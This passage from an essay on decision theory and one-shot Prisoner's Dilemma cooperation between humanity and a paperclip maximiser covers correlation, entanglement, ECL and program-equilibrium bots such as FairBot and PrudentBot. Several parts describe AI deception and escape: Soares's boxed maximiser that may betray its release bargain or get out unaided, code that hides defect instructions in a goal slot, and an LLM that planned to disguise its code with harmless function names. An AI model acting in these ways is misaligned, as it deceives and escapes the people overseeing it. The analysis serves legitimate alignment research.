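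A person could try to set her feelings aside and decide by reasoning alone. If she succeeded, the case for convergence would apply to her better than to most people. She would also have to judge whether she had succeeded, which is hard to do by introspection.

### Predicting is not mirroring

A maximiser might know exactly what a human will do without reasoning the way she does. The human's choice should depend on how the maximiser's action would vary with hers. The table below gives her payoff against four kinds of maximiser, of which the second and third predict her perfectly.

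| What the maximiser does | Human cooperates | Human defects | She does better by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons as she does and so makes the same choice | 2 | 1 | Cooperating |
| Predicts her choice and copies it | 2 | 1 | Cooperating |
| Predicts her choice and does what is best for itself given the prediction | 0 | 1 | Defecting |
| Cooperates whatever she does | 2 | 3 | Defecting |

The third maximiser always defects, because defection is its best response to either choice. Its excellent prediction is no use to either player.

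This remains true if the maximiser predicts the human's choice by simulating her perfectly. Her procedure then runs inside the maximiser, and if she follows timeless decision theory, she would count that run as one of the places where her computation has an effect. But the maximiser learns from the simulation only what she will do, and it must still decide how to respond. If it responds to "cooperate" and "defect" in the same way, her choice makes no difference to its move.

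The second maximiser gives the human the same incentive as a mirror image would, but it is hard to see why it would copy her. Once it has predicted that she will cooperate, it can get three paperclips by defecting and only two by cooperating. It has a reason to copy her only if she would have defected against a maximiser that didn't copy her. She must therefore predict its behaviour too, whereas players who mirror each other don't need to make these predictions.

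Good prediction can remove a reason to cooperate. *Superintelligent AIs* raises the possibility that superintelligent systems will know in great detail how humans behave, and so won't need to cooperate to make human cooperation more likely. For a maximiser that follows EDT, its own cooperation is evidence that the human will cooperate too, but only while it doesn't know what she will do. Once it knows, it is choosing between three paperclips and two. *Superintelligent AIs* replies that a rational agent should commit itself to a policy before it learns such things. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) would act as if it had done so. This doesn't help a human facing a maximiser that never made the commitment and already knows how she will choose.

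### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separates three reasons for cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In his example, two civilisations see each other through a wormhole for the first and only time, and each sends one person to play. Cooperating gives a player a 1% chance of dying, while defecting gives the other player a 2% chance. Each player's risk is 1% if both cooperate and 2% if both defect. If only one defects, the defector runs no risk and the cooperator runs a risk of about 3%. These outcomes are spaced almost exactly like payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

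The first reason is *kindness*. Suppose a player values the other's survival at a fraction k of her own. Cooperating spares him a 2% risk, which matters as much to her as a 2k% risk to herself, and it adds 1% to her own risk. She should therefore cooperate if k is above one half.

The second is *correlation* between the two players' decisions, which may exist because both are people taken out of their ordinary lives and asked how nice to be to an alien. Christiano measures correlation as the probability that one player cooperates if the other does, minus the probability that he cooperates if the other defects. If it exceeds one half, an EDT agent should cooperate even if she cares nothing for the other player.

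The third reason, *reciprocity*, doesn't require the players to be alike. Her decision may be correlated with the other player's *prediction* of it, and he may cooperate only with people he expects to cooperate with him. Suppose he predicts correctly 90% of the time, whichever choice she makes. He cooperates with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. The difference is 0.8, so she should cooperate. If he were right only 70% of the time, the difference would be 0.4, and reciprocity alone wouldn't be enough reason to cooperate.

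Because all three are measured against the same cost, they add up. In this game, a player should cooperate if

kindness + correlation + reciprocity > 1/2.

Neither humanity nor a paperclip maximiser values what the other wants, so neither would cooperate out of kindness. Any cooperation between them has to come from correlation between their decisions or from reciprocity.

Christiano finds correlation very hard to estimate. He thinks it probably isn't zero but may be extremely small, because a player already has other evidence about what her opponent will do. For example, if she has watched many other people play the game, her own choice adds little to that evidence. He expects correlation to matter more if she follows UDT, because a UDT agent chooses her policy without first taking such observations into account.

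He isn't optimistic about reciprocity alone either. It requires players who can reason about each other far better than people can today, though not necessarily through full simulations. The other player must also have a policy of rewarding cooperation. For an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT), reciprocity matters only if the other player predicts her by simulating her and she can't tell whether she is the simulation.

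The same commenter who divided decisions into layers doubts that correlation and reciprocity are distinct. People may have evolved to be kind partly because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons, in which case a kind impulse is a sort of prediction about the other player. The distinction may well be blurred between two humans, but it is much clearer when a human faces a maximiser that can predict her without resembling her, because its accurate predictions are not evidence that their decisions are correlated.

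### What entanglement requires

Jim Buhler has examined how alike two players must be for their decisions to be correlated. He calls two decisions *entangled* if whatever one player does, the other does too. On his account, a player will cooperate for superrational reasons if she gives enough credence both to her decision being entangled with the other player's and to superrationality, the view that she should take entanglement into account when choosing.

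Two copies of a CDT agent show why Buhler needs both conditions. Their decisions are entangled, but neither copy treats this as a reason to cooperate, so both defect. Two unrelated CDT agents also both defect, but Buhler calls that a coincidence.

According to Buhler, two players' decisions are entangled only if the players have compatible decision theories, form their beliefs in corresponding ways, and have seen compatible evidence. In his example, John and Arif both follow EDT, but John believes that their decisions are entangled and Arif doesn't. John therefore has a reason to cooperate that Arif lacks. A human and a maximiser could likewise follow the same decision theory and still act differently, because they had different evidence about each other or drew different conclusions from the same evidence. This makes the convergence argument harder to use, since all capable reasoners could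 arrive at the same decision theory without their decisions being entangled.

One commenter thought Buhler's conditions were too strict. Suppose Alice and Bob form their beliefs by entirely different methods from entirely different evidence, but happen to end up with the same beliefs, including the belief that they have the same beliefs and the same decision procedure. The commenter argued that they should cooperate regardless of how they formed their beliefs.

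Buhler answered that believing in entanglement doesn't create it. Suppose Bob is a simple program that always cooperates. Alice might believe that her decision is entangled with his and cooperate for that reason, but he would cooperate even if she defected. Their mutual cooperation would be a coincidence, and she would be passing up a higher payoff.

Buhler and the commenter seem to be answering different questions. If Alice holds the beliefs the commenter describes, it makes sense for her to cooperate. Buhler asks when such beliefs would be true, and the origins of the players' beliefs matter to that question. His question is more pressing for humanity and the maximiser, because nobody has told either side that they reason alike.

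### A human who is 60% sure

Suppose a human thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the maximiser's decision procedure is isomorphic to hers and that it is in a corresponding situation, so that its choice will match hers. Otherwise, she expects it to defect. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

- If she cooperates, she gets 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Her expected payoff is 1.2.
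- If she defects, an isomorphic maximiser also defects, and so does any other. She gets 1 for certain.

Under EDT, she should therefore cooperate. The earlier result that an EDT agent with these payoffs needs a match probability above 3/4 doesn't apply here, because it assumed that a match was equally likely whichever choice the agent made. Here a match has probability 0.6 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, because a maximiser that doesn't reason as she does will defect anyway and match her defection by accident. If a is the probability that the maximiser is isomorphic to her, cooperating is worth 2a and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate whenever a is above one half.

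The two thresholds also apply to different probabilities, one that the procedures are isomorphic and the other that the choices match. If a maximiser that wasn't isomorphic to her were equally likely to cooperate or defect, it would match her half the time by chance, so a 1/2 probability of isomorphism would give a 3/4 probability of a match. Under both thresholds, her cooperation has to raise the probability that the maximiser cooperates by more than one half, which is also the threshold in Christiano's game.

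The appendix to Buhler's analysis shows that if the payoffs are *additively decomposable*, a player can ignore what an unentangled opponent would do. This means that her payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on her action and another that depends only on the other player's. Payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 have this property, because cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the other player's cooperation always raises it by 2. So the threshold is 1/2 even if an unentangled maximiser would always cooperate. In that case, she would expect 2 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, the same advantage of 0.2 as before.

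Hofstadter's dollar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't have this property. If g is the probability that an unentangled opponent cooperates, a player should cooperate when the probability of entanglement is above

(g + 1)/(g + 3).

The threshold is 1/3 if an unentangled opponent always defects and 1/2 if he always cooperates. It rises as an unentangled opponent becomes more likely to cooperate because, with Hofstadter's payoffs, a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

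The human's choice may be evidence about whether the maximiser is isomorphic to her. Suppose she notices that she is inclined to cooperate mainly because she feels guilty about defecting. A paperclip maximiser probably has no counterpart to that feeling, so if she cooperates, her probability that they are isomorphic might fall from 0.6 to 0.45. Cooperating would then be worth 0.9, while defecting would still be worth 1. EDT uses the probability given that she cooperates, so she has to consider why she would cooperate before settling on a number.

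The 0.6 figure is also an input to her decision. A maximiser in a corresponding position would be equally unsure about her. If it could study human minds but she couldn't study its mind, it might be certain that the two procedures differed. It would then defect, even if it followed the same decision theory and would have cooperated had it known only what she knows. She has to allow for this possibility in her 0.6 as well.

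### Do different values weaken the link?

Much of the work on correlation between agents with different values concerns *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), a later name for the proposal in Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* to cooperate superrationally with distant civilisations. Like mirroring between humanity and the maximiser, ECL depends on whether one agent's choice is evidence about the choices of agents who want something else. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* first considers this for two groups of humans, those who mainly want to bring about good futures and those who mainly want to prevent suffering. One argument suggests that values make no difference, because the reasoning in favour of helping the other group is almost the same for both groups. A person who accepts that reasoning should therefore expect members of both groups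 to accept it too.

Against this, Finnveden observes that people learn how others respond to such arguments mostly by watching what others do. A person's own decision may give her extra evidence mainly about people who are especially like her, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity. He is unsure, but guesses that his decisions give at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do.

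He thinks the link is probably weaker with AI systems whose values differ greatly from those their makers intended. Human choices are better evidence about evolved aliens than about such systems, because an AI's mind and the decisions it faces probably differ more from a human's. In Yudkowsky's game, both sides face the same kind of choice, but their minds still differ.

In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden describes a related difficulty. When agents face different situations, it can be unclear which action by one corresponds to which action by another. The correspondence is clearer for general policies, such as being more inclined to help other value systems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs already match cooperation with cooperation, so humanity and the maximiser don't have this problem.

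DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making that conflicts with the argument that values make no difference. In this model, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Finnveden gives weight to both possibilities, and neither he nor DiGiovanni has a way of measuring the correlation. DiGiovanni's view fits better with how people decide, because their values affect which considerations they notice and which habits they form, while the opposing view better suits an ideal reasoner who follows the same abstract argument whatever her values.

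A correlation strong enough for ECL can be far too weak to justify cooperating in a single game. Suppose a human's cooperation guaranteed that an exact copy of her would cooperate, but raised the probability that the maximiser would cooperate by only 10 percentage points. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, she would give up 1 point by cooperating and gain an expected 0.2 points from the maximiser's response. Advocates of ECL can accept weak correlations because they consider an enormous number of distant agents, whose small responses add up, but humanity has only one opponent in Yudkowsky's game.

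### Would a maximiser be generous?

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argues that a paperclip maximiser that follows a logical decision theory would cooperate only when this gets it more paperclips. He is replying to some people's suggestion that an artificial superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies, because agents who follow such theories cooperate with one another.

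He illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the million dollars is in the first box whatever the player chooses. An agent who follows a logical decision theory takes both boxes. In the usual version she takes only one, because the predictor's action depends on her choice. Similarly, she defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

Soares allows one exception, in which a player does better to cooperate even with rocks. Suppose only 10% of the opponents a player might meet are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate with a player only if that player cooperates with them and would also cooperate with a rock. He doubts that real opponents are much like this.

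Soares's main example is a human who has a maximiser locked in a box and would like to release it in return for half the universe. Suppose she doesn't really understand its mind but thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep the bargain. That gives her a quarter of the universe in expectation, which may sound better than her other options, so she lets it out. But she would also have released a treacherous maximiser that looked the same to her, so the maximiser gains nothing by keeping the bargain. To give it a reason to keep its word, she must be able to tell whether it will, and release it only if it will. Soares expects that anyone who understood its mind well enough to do this could build an AI that shared human values instead. He also expects a real superintelligence to get out of the box without any bargain.

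None of this contradicts the claim that players who mirror each other should cooperate. Soares says that a paperclip maximiser would cooperate with other followers of logical decision theories in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, when that gets it more paperclips. In his box example, by contrast, the human acts first and the maximiser decides much later whether to repay her. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* similarly says that agents who trade without any causal contact usually want to verify that their partner is cooperating, whereas agents who rely on correlation don't. If the maximiser's reasoning really did mirror the human's, she wouldn't need to check whether it would cooperate.

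But Soares's argument does bear on the human who was 60% sure. She cooperates with every maximiser that looks like this one to her, including those that aren't isomorphic to her. If the maximiser could alter its procedure without her noticing, it would do best to break the isomorphism and defect. So her estimate has to be about a procedure that the maximiser already has and either can't or won't alter for this purpose. An alteration made by reasoning that she also went through wouldn't break the isomorphism, because she would make the corresponding change herself.

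Although Christiano and Soares reach different conclusions, both think that a human would have to understand the other player unusually well before prediction could support cooperation. Christiano is more hopeful about players who care impartially about what happens across a large universe and may face many such games. Soares mostly considers a single maximiser that humans have already built and that is about to take control of their part of the universe.

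They could still disagree about how strong a link has to be, because that depends on how much an agent gives up by cooperating. Soares puts one star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. If a maximiser could give up one star system in return for being released, even a tiny chance that its release depended on this would make the trade worthwhile. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could become confident enough to rule out even that chance. One critic accepts his argument about large shares of the universe but rejects his arguments about very small ones. In Yudkowsky's game, the maximiser loses half as much by cooperating as it gains if humanity cooperates. Soares would need only a far weaker claim to conclude that it should defect, namely that its choice changes the probability of human cooperation by less than one half.

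## What changes if the players can inspect each other?

So far, humanity has had to guess how the maximiser reasons. Suppose instead that each player writes a program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and then returns "cooperate" or "defect". The payoffs are still those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but each player now chooses a program instead of an action.

Inspection gives even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) a possible reason to cooperate. Humanity can't affect the maximiser's choice in the original game, but in the new game the maximiser's program reads humanity's program, so submitting a different program may change what the maximiser's program returns.

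A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by switching to a different program while the other player's stayed the same. Two programs that always defect are an equilibrium, because a player who switched would get at most P. But some pairs of programs that cooperate with each other are also equilibria.

### Cooperating only with a copy

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to the 1980s. Binmore, the critic of the twins argument, suggested that players modelled as computer programs might exchange their code before a game, though he still considered cooperation irrational. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates with itself and never cooperates with a defector. Moshe Tennenholtz described it again in 2004, in the paper that introduced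 program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot.

```
function clique_bot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_own_code:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. It can reproduce that text by storing a template of it with one gap and filling the gap with the template, a technique programmers call quining. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on.

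If both players submit CliqueBot, both get R. If the maximiser submits anything else, humanity's CliqueBot defects and the maximiser gets P at most. Since the maximiser prefers R to P, it has no reason to switch, and neither does humanity. The argument doesn't require comparing lives with paperclips, so players with different values can cooperate this way if they submit exactly the same text.

Two players who have never been in contact are unlikely to write identical programs. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots defect against each other even if the only difference between them is how they encode programs as numbers. They compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

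A difference in values can also prevent a match if the players write their values into their programs. Suppose humanity's program begins with the line `GOAL = "lives saved"`, the maximiser's begins with `GOAL = "paperclips"`, and the rest is identical. The two texts differ, so both programs defect, even if neither program uses that line.

### Blanking out the goal

We can repair this by having each program ignore the goal when it compares the two texts.

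```
GOAL = "lives saved"

function blank_bot(opponent_code):
    if blank_goal(opponent_code) == blank_goal(my_own_code):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Here `blank_goal` deletes whatever stands after `GOAL =`. Humanity's program and its paperclip twin now match, so both cooperate.

But the deleted part could contain instructions, because a utility function is often a piece of code. If the maximiser's slot contained an instruction to return "defect", `blank_goal` would delete the only evidence. Humanity's program would then find a match and cooperate, and the maximiser would get T. Each program must therefore check that the other's slot contains only data, such as a word in quotation marks, and no instructions that the computer could run.

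Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general result about such hiding places. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but plays whichever action the player wants. If the players don't randomise over programs, the only outcomes they can reach in a program equilibrium are the Nash equilibria of the original game without inspection, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

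If the programs use their goals to decide what to do, each must also check that their shared rule returns "cooperate" for both sets of payoffs. Suppose the rule is to cooperate when r, the value of mutual cooperation on the 0-to-1 scale, is at least 1/2. Humanity's program, with r = 2/3, would cooperate, but the maximiser's, with r = 0.2, would defect, even though the two programs are identical once the goals are blank. `blank_bot` doesn't need this check because it never uses the goal.

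Even with these checks, renaming one variable in the maximiser's program would make both programs defect. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it. They wanted a program that could work out for itself whether its opponent would cooperate.

### Proving that the other player will cooperate

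A program can try to predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

FairBot instead looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because we can encode programs as numbers, a statement of arithmetic can express a claim about what a program returns.

```
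function fair_bot(opponent_code):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "the opponent cooperates with fair_bot":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Barasz and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Its player therefore never gets S. Being unexploitable doesn't make a program good at cooperating, though, since a program that always defects is unexploitable too.

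When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

The notation □X means that Peano arithmetic proves X. Löb's theorem is that if Peano arithmetic proves "□X → X" (if X is provable, then X is true), it also proves X.

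This is surprising because it seems that Peano arithmetic should be able to prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for every statement X. But when X is "0 = 1", "□X → X" means that there is no proof of 0 = 1, which is equivalent to Peano arithmetic being consistent. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic could prove this, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So it can prove "□X → X" only for statements it can prove anyway.

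Suppose humanity and the maximiser have each written a FairBot. Let A be the statement that humanity's program cooperates with the maximiser's, and B the statement that the maximiser's program cooperates with humanity's. Barasz and colleagues give the following proof.

1. □A → B. If there is a proof that humanity's program cooperates, the maximiser's program cooperates. This is how the maximiser's program works.
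2. □B → A, for the same reason with the players swapped.
3. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the first two steps.
4. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both programs cooperate contains a proof that each does.
5. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 3 and 4.
6. A and B. This follows from step 5 by Löb's theorem.

Every step can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds that its opponent provably cooperates and returns "cooperate".

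The proof uses only the fact that each program cooperates when it can prove that the other does. The players therefore don't need shared values or isomorphic algorithms, and their programs can be in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable common system can. Hofstadter's players cooperate because they expect to reason alike, whereas FairBot only needs to prove that its opponent will cooperate.

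Utilities matter again when the players decide which programs to submit. If humanity submits FairBot, the maximiser can get R, P or S, depending on its program, but never T. It prefers R to P and S, so it can't do better than submit FairBot as well. The same is true of humanity. Each player only needs to rank the outcomes as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so their values of r and p can differ.

The logic itself does not favour cooperation. Exchanging the two actions in FairBot's code gives a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. If we also exchange the actions in the proof that two FairBots cooperate, we get a proof that two of these new programs defect against each other, even though their default is more trusting than FairBot's.

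Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to work out what happens when length-limited versions of the two programs meet. Exchanging the actions in both programs must reverse both moves. But it also turns each program into the other, so the same two programs meet with their places swapped. Both can be true only if the programs make opposite choices. FairBot is unexploitable, so it can't be the one that cooperates. It therefore defects, and the trusting program cooperates.

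### Opponents that always cooperate

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, FairBot gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent both cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects.

The second proof needs a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic with an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that this program cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including that the program cooperates. To show that FairBot's search fails, PrudentBot must therefore assume consistency, because Peano arithmetic can't prove its own. With the added axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and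 with other PrudentBots.

The table below shows what a player gets from each program, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Player's program | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent is an exact copy | Opponent is the same program in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

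FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, but Barasz and colleagues argue that it shouldn't. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by spreading it.

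No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with every other one. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such opponents to arise naturally, but they found no satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes them.

### Searches that have to end

As defined so far, FairBot could search forever if no proof exists. A practical version must give up after checking every proof up to some length k. Two such programs might seem unable to cooperate, because each would have to prove that the other proves that it proves something, and so on, and no proof of limited length could contain this endless chain.

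*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) solves this problem with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every large enough k, a certain statement about k is true if that statement has a proof no longer than k. Then such a proof exists for every large enough k. Two FairBots limited to proofs no longer than k therefore cooperate once k is large enough.

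The theorem guarantees that a large enough k exists, but it doesn't show how large k must be. Checking every proof up to length k is also impractical. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what such programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running them, and checked the results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it must prove that the copy's search for a proof fails when the copy plays a program that always defects. Proving that a search fails can take more steps than the search itself, and both programs have the same limit k on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues show that two length-limited PrudentBots may cooperate or defect, depending on the answer to an open problem about how briefly a formal system can prove that it has no short contradictions.

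These programs are also easy to misjudge. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives examples of programs that cooperate where one might expect them to defect, and of others that do the reverse. One of the programs defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues expected this program to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent when k is large enough.

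This happens because in ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the program finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". It then defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true, whatever the opponent does. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem this makes it provable. This is an example of Schwarz's worry about supposing that a function returns something other than what it actually returns. FairBot avoids the problem because it searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, not for a proof of what would follow from its own cooperation.

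### Why submit such a program?

Two FairBots form an equilibrium, but so do two programs that always defect. A player who chooses a program once, without knowing which one the other will submit, needs a reason to expect the cooperative equilibrium.

Against every program in the table, PrudentBot does at least as well as always defecting, and it does better against FairBot and other PrudentBots. A player who expects to meet only programs like these therefore has a reason to submit PrudentBot, even if she thinks her opponent will probably defect. This reasoning doesn't depend on what she values, so the maximiser could follow it too. It does assume that the searches have no length limit, because with a limit PrudentBot might not cooperate with a copy of itself.

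Duclaux and colleagues studied the choice between equilibria by simulating populations of eight kinds of program, including a length-limited FairBot. Programs met at random, and those that earned more became more common. Every population started as a random mixture and ended up fully cooperative. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of populations did. This is good evidence that cooperation can spread when many programs compete over a long period, but humanity and the maximiser each submit a program only once.

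The players must also be unable to change their programs after the exchange, and each must be sure that the other can't. Otherwise, if humanity knew that the maximiser had submitted FairBot, it would want to show the maximiser a cooperative program and then run one that defects. This assurance would be hard to arrange in Yudkowsky's story, because the two sides share only a brief link between dimensions.

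Inspection supports cooperation only if each side can read the other's program. If humanity can't read the maximiser's program, the maximiser can switch to defection without humanity's program reacting. Both sides then defect, as they do when a self-interested maximiser merely predicts humanity's choice.

People don't have source code to hand over. Barasz and colleagues think that humans' ability to read each other only slightly resembles what their programs do. They consider governments and companies, which have written rules, a closer comparison, though still not a straightforward one. They don't claim to have shown that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

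### Seeing only how similar the players are

Players may know something about each other without being able to read each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers players who each submit a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action. Each policy receives a single number that measures how different the two policies are, possibly with random error.

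In their simplest example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and its policy cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The true difference is the distance between the two thresholds, and each policy observes this plus its own random error, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

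If both thresholds are 1, the true difference is 0 and both policies always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount d in order to defect more often. The true difference rises to d. The other policy still has a threshold of 1, so it now defects with probability d. The player's own policy defects with probability 2d, because its threshold is lower by d and the difference is higher by d. Defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1, and the other player's defection always lowers it by 3. On average, the player therefore gains 2d and loses 3d, so it does better to keep its threshold at 1.

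Oesterheld and colleagues prove that players who see only a single number measuring how different they are can reach just as many outcomes in equilibrium as players who can read each other's code. If an outcome gives each player at least as much as an opponent could hold it to, which is P in a Prisoner's Dilemma, then some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure can be as crude as 0 for "similar" and 1 for "different".

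However, the theorem allows measures invented to produce a particular outcome. More natural conditions narrow the possibilities. Suppose the game is symmetric and additively decomposable, exact copies always count as the most similar, and the measure treats the players alike and reveals little about very different policies. Then the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this means they cooperate with the same probability.

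The researchers also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. They made the game harder by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with two complicated mathematical functions. Each network produced its own function, and its closeness to each of those two determined how cooperative it counted as. Full mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and full mutual defection gave each −5. The networks took turns adjusting to do better against each other.

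Networks that started at random generally learned to defect, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. This makes sense because a network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until they do the same.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to defect when it was large. They then trained against each other, and in 26 of the runs they settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all runs was −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection. The networks had cooperated almost fully before training against each other, so some of that cooperation disappeared once each began adjusting to the other.

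This work measures similarity between policies, not goals. The researchers gave both networks the same inputs and measured how far apart their outputs were. A human and a paperclip maximiser with the same threshold would count as identical, and so as more similar than two humans with different thresholds. But both networks had the same payoffs, so the experiments don't test players with different values. Different values could still matter indirectly if they led the players to choose different policies.

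Duclaux and colleagues vary how much programs know about each other. Each program receives the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs, and cooperates if the opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removes.

In the simulations, cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. When programs required a probability of at least 0.8 before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. These figures assume information that tends to confuse programs that behave alike. With a required probability of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The thresholds depend on the eight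 programs and on an assumption about the open problem that affects PrudentBot, but they show that players may not need to know everything about each other to cooperate.

### Programs that language models write

Language models can now read and write programs for these games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models understand such code by giving them 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with random strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time. A reader with this ability could often recognise that two programs work the same way even if one refers to lives and the other to paperclips.

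They then had models write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's current code, and between matches the models could read the opponent's previous program and revise their own. Each match lasted ten rounds, so the programs could also reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs relied most on reading code in the first match, then moved towards simple strategies that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence about the one-shot game.

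In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two instances of the model wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played each other for 20 rounds. Over ten such runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Much of this cooperation may have come from the instructions, which were the same for both instances and also suggested falling back on strategies such as copying the opponent's last move.

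The main experiments instructed some models to be cooperative and allowed others to deceive. In a different game, one of the deceptive models planned to hide a search for its best move behind functions with harmless names, so that a casual reader would mistake the program for a simpler one. A program like FairBot would be harder to fool, because misleading names don't affect what it can prove. But all the models were told to maximise their own score, so the experiments compared different ways of pursuing the same kind of goal. They did not test how programs would treat an opponent with a different kind of goal.

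## What if the symmetry is only partial?

A human and a paperclip maximiser may follow the same decision procedure but differ in how tempted they are to defect, because their utilities for the four outcomes would rarely be spaced in exactly the same way.

### A skewed game

Suppose the human has the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the maximiser has 10, 2, 1 and 0. The human's payoff is listed first in each cell.

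| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 10 |
| **Human defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the human should cooperate if the probability that both make the same choice is above 3/4, and the maximiser should cooperate if it is above 10/11. Suppose both believe this probability is 0.8, whichever action they choose. The human expects 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so she cooperates. The maximiser expects 1.6 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting, so it defects. When both act on the belief that their choices will probably match, their choices therefore differ. If the human foresees that the maximiser will defect, she will defect too, and both will get 1.

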